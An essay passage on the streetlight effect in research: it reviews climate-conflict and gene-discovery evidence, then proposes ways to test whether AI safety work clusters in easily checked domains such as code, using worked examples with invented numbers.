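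### Climate and conflict

In 2018, Courtland Adams and three colleagues tested for a streetlight effect in research on whether climate change leads to violent conflict. They compared how often 124 articles discussed each of 183 countries. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths came up almost three times as often as otherwise similar countries with fewer. None of the ten countries most exposed to climate change was among the ten most studied. Former British colonies were also studied more, probably because they have better records. The team concluded that the field favours convenient places and overstates the link between climate and conflict.

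Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepted that the choice of countries was biased but rejected the conclusion that this bias had overstated the link between climate and conflict, because a more representative set might have shown a stronger link. Levy also objected that counting papers ignores their findings. The team had cited two papers as examples of poor case selection, but one found no effect of climate on land conflicts and the other concluded that people had exaggerated the role of climate.

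Others defended the focus on violent places. Burke and Hsiang (2018), in *Climate and conflict research can support policy decision-making*, compared it to studying risk factors in people with a high chance of developing cancer. Hendrix, in *The Sophomore Curse*, replied to this kind of argument that doctors who examine only sick patients will misjudge what causes the disease. Hendrix, who had reviewed the study for the journal, found its evidence of a streetlight effect compelling but thought the effect had ordinary causes, because researchers prefer to work where they speak the language and the government leaves them alone.

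Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019), in *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, repeated the test with a broader measure of attention, based on searches of leading journals. They found an even stronger streetlight effect, but they also found that countries under more climate stress received more attention, which the first team had not found. The results therefore depended partly on how the researchers measured attention.

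The dispute about overstatement is still hard to settle. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* combined far more studies than earlier reviews and found a smaller but still clear average effect. Levy's critics could see this as support, but it doesn't show that the choice of countries had inflated the earlier estimates. Similarly, evidence that safety researchers favour code would not show that they overestimate how well their methods work.

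### How data can narrow a search

A field can end up searching under a streetlight even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) explain this with a simple model in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. In the model, five researchers choose among five projects, then choose again after seeing the results. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Researchers who choose the same project each receive its full value.

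If they know nothing in advance, they spread out and try all five projects. Each earns 3.6 on average in the first round. In the second round, they all choose the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. A researcher who explores alone in the first round, and returns to the known project unless the new one is worth 15, can expect:

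3.6 + (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × 6) = 11.4

Exploring therefore looks like a mistake to each researcher, so they all choose the known project and get 12 instead of 14.6. None of them considers that exploring would also have helped the other four.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested for a streetlight effect with 180 people, who played 720 group rounds of a game about finding gems in mountains. Groups that knew where to find a gem of middling value earned 5% less than groups with no information, and were 56% less likely to find the most valuable kind. Knowing the location of a low-value gem made no significant difference. The effect weakened when players had to compete for the same gem and disappeared when competition was strongest.

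The researchers then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of several thousand diseases, comparing diseases whose best genetic lead by 2000 was middling with diseases that had only weak leads. Those with a middling lead were 11 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough in the main regression, although the paper's abstract gives 16. For Tangier disease, a cholesterol disorder, scientists found a moderately promising gene in 1982 and didn't identify the real cause until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, they had only weak leads, searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

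Diseases with middling leads might just be harder to explain. To address this, the team relied on scientists' tendency to start with genes that humans share with laboratory mice, which are cheaper to study. For some diseases, more of these shared genes happen to be middling leads, so scientists are more likely to find one early. The result held when the team used only this variation between diseases. Diseases with middling leads also had longer delays when the team compared only diseases for which someone eventually found a strong gene, so the delays weren't just due to scientists rightly giving up when there was nothing to find. One weakness is that the score for a gene's value depends partly on how many sources support it, and so partly on how much attention it has had.

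In AI safety, a method with decent published results on a coding benchmark could have the same effect as the middling gem. If it does, we would expect researchers to try fewer new approaches after those results are published.

### Does research follow harm?

The most direct test for AI safety would compare each domain's share of research with its share of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that code accounts for 60% of safety papers and 20% of harm:

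over-representation = 60% / 20% = 3

Suppose code accounted for 60% of papers and 20% of harm. Its ratio of paper share to harm share would be 3, while the other domains, with 40% of papers and 80% of harm, would have a ratio of 0.5. High ratios in domains that are easy to check and low ratios elsewhere would support the claim of a streetlight effect. Ratios near 1, or ratios unrelated to how easy a domain is to check, would count against it.

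Researchers don't yet have either number, because existing counts of safety papers don't record the test domain. The closest comparison is *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which compares 2,863 risks described by developers, 967 from research frameworks and 869 incidents in a public database. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which developers and researchers both underrepresented.

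A streetlight effect would predict a different mismatch from this one. Threats to society and human agency are among the hardest harms to check automatically, yet researchers gave them more weight than they had in the incidents. However, the study counted the risks that people list, not the ones they test methods against, and a researcher who worries about human agency can still run every experiment on code.

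The incident database is also a poor measure of harm for this purpose because it relies on media reports. A journalist can report a fraud with a faked voice the day after it happens, but people who slowly lose a skill rarely make the news. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures of language models in use, probably has the same problem. Damage to reputation makes up 87% of the harms to organisations in it, as one would expect if failures are mostly recorded because they embarrass someone in public.

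*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) provides some evidence of neglect. Its sample included only 6 papers from companies and 16 from universities on how AI influences people's behaviour, and none on addiction or relationships with AI. But without an estimate of how much harm these cause, nobody can calculate the ratio of research to harm.

A better measure would also count harm that nobody reported. Criminologists do this by asking random samples of households about crimes, including those never reported to the police. Researchers could similarly ask a random sample of people about their money, health, work and relationships, and compare users of different AI systems. A survey would still miss catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Researchers would have to rely on forecasts for those, and because forecasts differ widely, they should calculate the ratio under several. In the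 invented example, code's ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2 as its share of the harm rose from 10% to 50%.

### When is uneven effort sensible?

Even a reliable ratio of 3 would not prove bias, because progress may be easier in code. Suppose that each doubling of effort in a domain prevents a fixed fraction of its original harm. If *h* is the domain's harm and *t* is that fraction, which represents tractability, then the most effective share of effort for the domain is:

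h × t / (the sum of h × t over all domains)

The table applies this to the invented example, in which code has 20% of the harm.

| Tractability of code compared with other domains | Best share of effort for code |
|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| Twice as high | 33% |
| Six times as high | 60% |
| Ten times as high | 71% |

If code were six times as tractable as other domains, the 60% share of papers that looked excessive would be exactly right. A critic would therefore have to estimate tractability as well as harm. More work on code is also justified if methods developed there reduce harm in other domains.

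How neglected a domain is also matters, because further work usually achieves less where many people are already working. Psychologists and doctors study chatbots and may publish in journals that a count of AI safety papers would miss. If they already cover counselling well, safety researchers could reasonably leave it to them. There could also be a case for less safety research on code, since security companies already work on protecting it. A fair count should therefore include all of this work, whether or not it is called AI safety.

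The hardest part is measuring tractability without the streetlight effect biasing the result. People tend to judge tractability by past progress, which is easiest to see where a program can measure it, so a domain may seem intractable only because nobody has paid for a good measure. Critics can avoid this by looking for useful studies that researchers could run now but haven't, as Stoeger and colleagues did with neglected genes. For example, a few teams have already run month-long randomised trials of chatbots, so others presumably could too. If many such studies would be affordable and informative but few people run them, low tractability can't explain the gap.

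### Does research follow verifiers?

Another test would examine what happens when a domain gains an automatic check. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes a similar test for cancer. A cancer trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longest for patients with good prospects. In one pair of prostate cancer trials, the trial for advanced disease took 3 years and the one for early disease took 18.

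Between 1973 and 2011, researchers registered nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where about 10% of patients survive five years. They registered about 6,000 for cancers that hadn't spread, where about 70% survive, and only about 500 for prevention. This pattern alone doesn't show that delay discourages research, because early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities.

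For some cancers, however, drug developers may use a surrogate measure instead of survival. Within this group, patients with better survival did not receive less research, which suggests that the long wait for survival results discouraged research on other cancers. But a sensible planner would also prefer quick projects, so Budish and colleagues compared funders. They found that long waits reduced privately funded research more than publicly funded research, which is better evidence of a distortion.

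A test for AI safety could use the same logic. Suppose someone releases a reliable program for checking contracts, but no such program exists for tax advice. With invented numbers, safety papers on contracts rise from 10 to 40 a year, while those on tax advice rise from 10 to 15. The estimated effect of the verifier is:

(40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 papers a year

This comparison is valid only if the two domains would otherwise have grown by the same amount. People often build a checker because interest in a domain is already growing, so researchers would need to compare the two domains' trends before the checker was released. The best cases would be checkers that became possible for unrelated reasons, such as a court deciding to publish its rulings in a form that programs can read.

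A streetlight effect would seem more likely if research repeatedly moved into domains after a verifier appeared, but not into similar domains after serious harm was discovered. It would seem less likely if verifiers made little difference, or if research followed harm whether or not a verifier existed. The dates of papers and benchmarks are public, but someone would have to label the papers by domain. Some movement toward domains with verifiers would be reasonable, because verifiers make research easier. Researchers could therefore also compare companies with publicly funded groups, as in the cancer study, although both may face the same pressure to publish.

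### Do methods keep their ranking?

If code is a good test bed, methods that do well on code should also do well elsewhere. Researchers could test this by applying the same methods in a checkable domain and an uncheckable one, and comparing how they rank in each. The table gives an invented example with five methods.

| Method | Rank in code | Rank in counselling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
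| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

Five methods form ten pairs. Eight pairs are in the same order in both domains, and two (A and B, D and E) are reversed. The Kendall correlation is the difference between these numbers divided by the number of pairs:

(8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no overall relationship, and −1 opposite rankings. The result of 0.6 looks encouraging, but five methods are too few to establish much, because two random rankings of five would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. With ten methods, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

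Counselling has no automatic check, so researchers would have to rank the methods there with expert panels or by following users over time. These measures are noisy, and noise alone can make the counselling ranking differ from the code ranking. To find out how much, researchers could rank the methods in counselling twice, with different experts and users each time. If those two rankings had a correlation of only 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 between the counselling and code rankings would be about as high as anyone could expect.

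Rankings also leave out the size of the benefit. All five methods could rank in the same order in counselling as in code even if none of them helped anyone in counselling, so researchers should report the gains as well. Gains that disappeared outside code would be evidence of a streetlight effect. So would a near-zero correlation between the code and counselling rankings, if the counselling rankings were reliable. Similar rankings and gains in both domains would be strong evidence that code is a sensible test bed.

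Existing transfer studies mostly compare abilities, not safety. For example, across the five models that Yin, Fu and colleagues trained, scores on competition mathematics and one of the chat tests have a Kendall correlation of −0.2. But the mathematics scores were within 2.2 points of one another, so the models' ranking in mathematics may be mostly noise.

### Can researchers predict transfer?

To test their beliefs about how well safety methods transfer, researchers would have to record their predictions before trying a method in a new domain. For example, they could state the probability that a guardrail developed on code will reduce harmful replies in counselling by at least a fifth, and specify how they will measure the reduction.

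The Brier score is a standard way to grade such predictions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team gives ten methods an 80% chance each of transferring, and four succeed:

0.4 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.40

Someone who claimed no knowledge and said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the team would have done.

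The case for a streetlight effect would be stronger if researchers consistently overestimated how well methods transfer from checkable domains to uncheckable ones, but not how well they transfer between checkable domains. Accurate predictions about transfer would weaken the case, even if most of the methods failed to transfer, because the researchers would have understood the limits of their results.

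No such record of predictions seems to exist for safety methods, although some people who study the field state their expectations or plans in advance. Silva and Oduro stated which results would contradict their expectations. One expectation would have failed if safety papers had used evidence from participants, deployed systems or audits about as often as ethics papers did. Navaie registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers, with two people coding each one. Nine of the ten papers in the pilot discussed remaining risks or uncertainty substantively. This is mild evidence that researchers don't hide the limits of their work, but it doesn't show whether they or their readers judge those limits correctly.

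Researchers could introduce another streetlight effect when they choose which predictions to follow up. If they checked only the predictions that are quick and inexpensive to test, they would learn little about transfer to domains where harm is slow or disputed. They could avoid this by choosing predictions at random and budgeting enough to follow users for months when a selected prediction requires it.
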